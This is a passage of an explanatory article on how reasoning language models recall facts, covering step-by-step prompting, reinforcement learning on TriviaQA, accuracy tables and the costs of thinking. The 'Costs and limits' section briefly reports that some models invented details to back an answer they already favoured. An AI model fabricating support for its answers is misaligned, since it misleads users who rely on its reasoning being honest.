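Models learn to think mainly by training on mathematics and programming problems, where the steps of a solution build on one another. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested whether models also think as well as they can when recalling facts. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think by default. Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose by 0.8 points on average, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell in three of the four models. The effect on recall is small, but it suggests that the models' usual thinking isn't the best they can do when recalling facts.

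The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. For each question, the model wrote eight attempts, each with its own thinking. An attempt earned 1 point for exactly the right answer, 0.5 if the right answer appeared within a longer one, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for the wrong format. Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable, without ever rewarding the thinking directly.

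For comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning it had generated for questions it answered correctly. The table gives accuracy after another model picked out one answer from each reply, except for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Test questions | Before training (%) | Fine-tuned on its own correct thinking (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
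| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. When only exact matches counted, the rise on TriviaQA was much larger, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of it came from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

Training did not clearly make the model's thinking a better search of memory. The thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average on TriviaQA, and Ma and Hewitt could not identify a consistent improvement in its content. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's thinking consisted only of the statement that the answer is Rudyard Kipling.

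Reinforcement learning can improve recall without any thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer immediately, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact covered by the training questions. Accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA, which is consistent with Ma and Hewitt's 9.9 points, and from 21–30% to 34–46% on Natural Questions. Asking the original models to think step by step gave smaller and less consistent gains.

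After this training, the models found as many right answers in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 attempts before, but the gain was much smaller at 256 attempts. The training had mostly turned answers that the models rarely gave into their first choice. When the right answer had not appeared once in 128 attempts before training, the trained models still gave it 6% to 13% of the time, compared with about 52% when it had appeared 9 to 16 times.

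About 18% of the training data consisted of questions that the models had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. Training on these questions alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Right answers to them occasionally turned up during training, and the reward made those answers more common. This stops working when right answers are too rare. On SimpleQA, which the models answered correctly only 4% to 5% of the time, none of the training methods helped. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning for all three models.

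### Costs and limits

Thinking makes answers slower and more expensive, and recite-and-answer needs 20 passages for a single question. In the strongest models on WikiProfile, 10% to 20% of facts are retrievable only with thinking, so a model that thinks about every question does so unnecessarily for most of them. Calderon and colleagues also report that thinking makes models unreliable on a few facts they could give directly.

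Longer thinking doesn't reliably help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without web access. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce invented answers. GPT-5 mini invented more answers when it thought longer, and such increases came largely from models attempting more questions. Some models also made up details to support an answer they already favoured. These results compare longer with shorter thinking, so they don't conflict with the gains from turning thinking on. They are consistent with the decline that Gekhman and colleagues found with very long filler.

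Longer thinking can be a sign that a model's answer is wrong. Before its extra training, GPT-OSS-20B wrote an average of 41 tokens on the TriviaQA questions it got right and 174 on those it got wrong. It presumably wrote more because the questions were hard, and the extra text often didn't lead to the answer. To think only when it helps, a model would have to detect beforehand both that its immediate answer is unreliable and that it has stored the fact.
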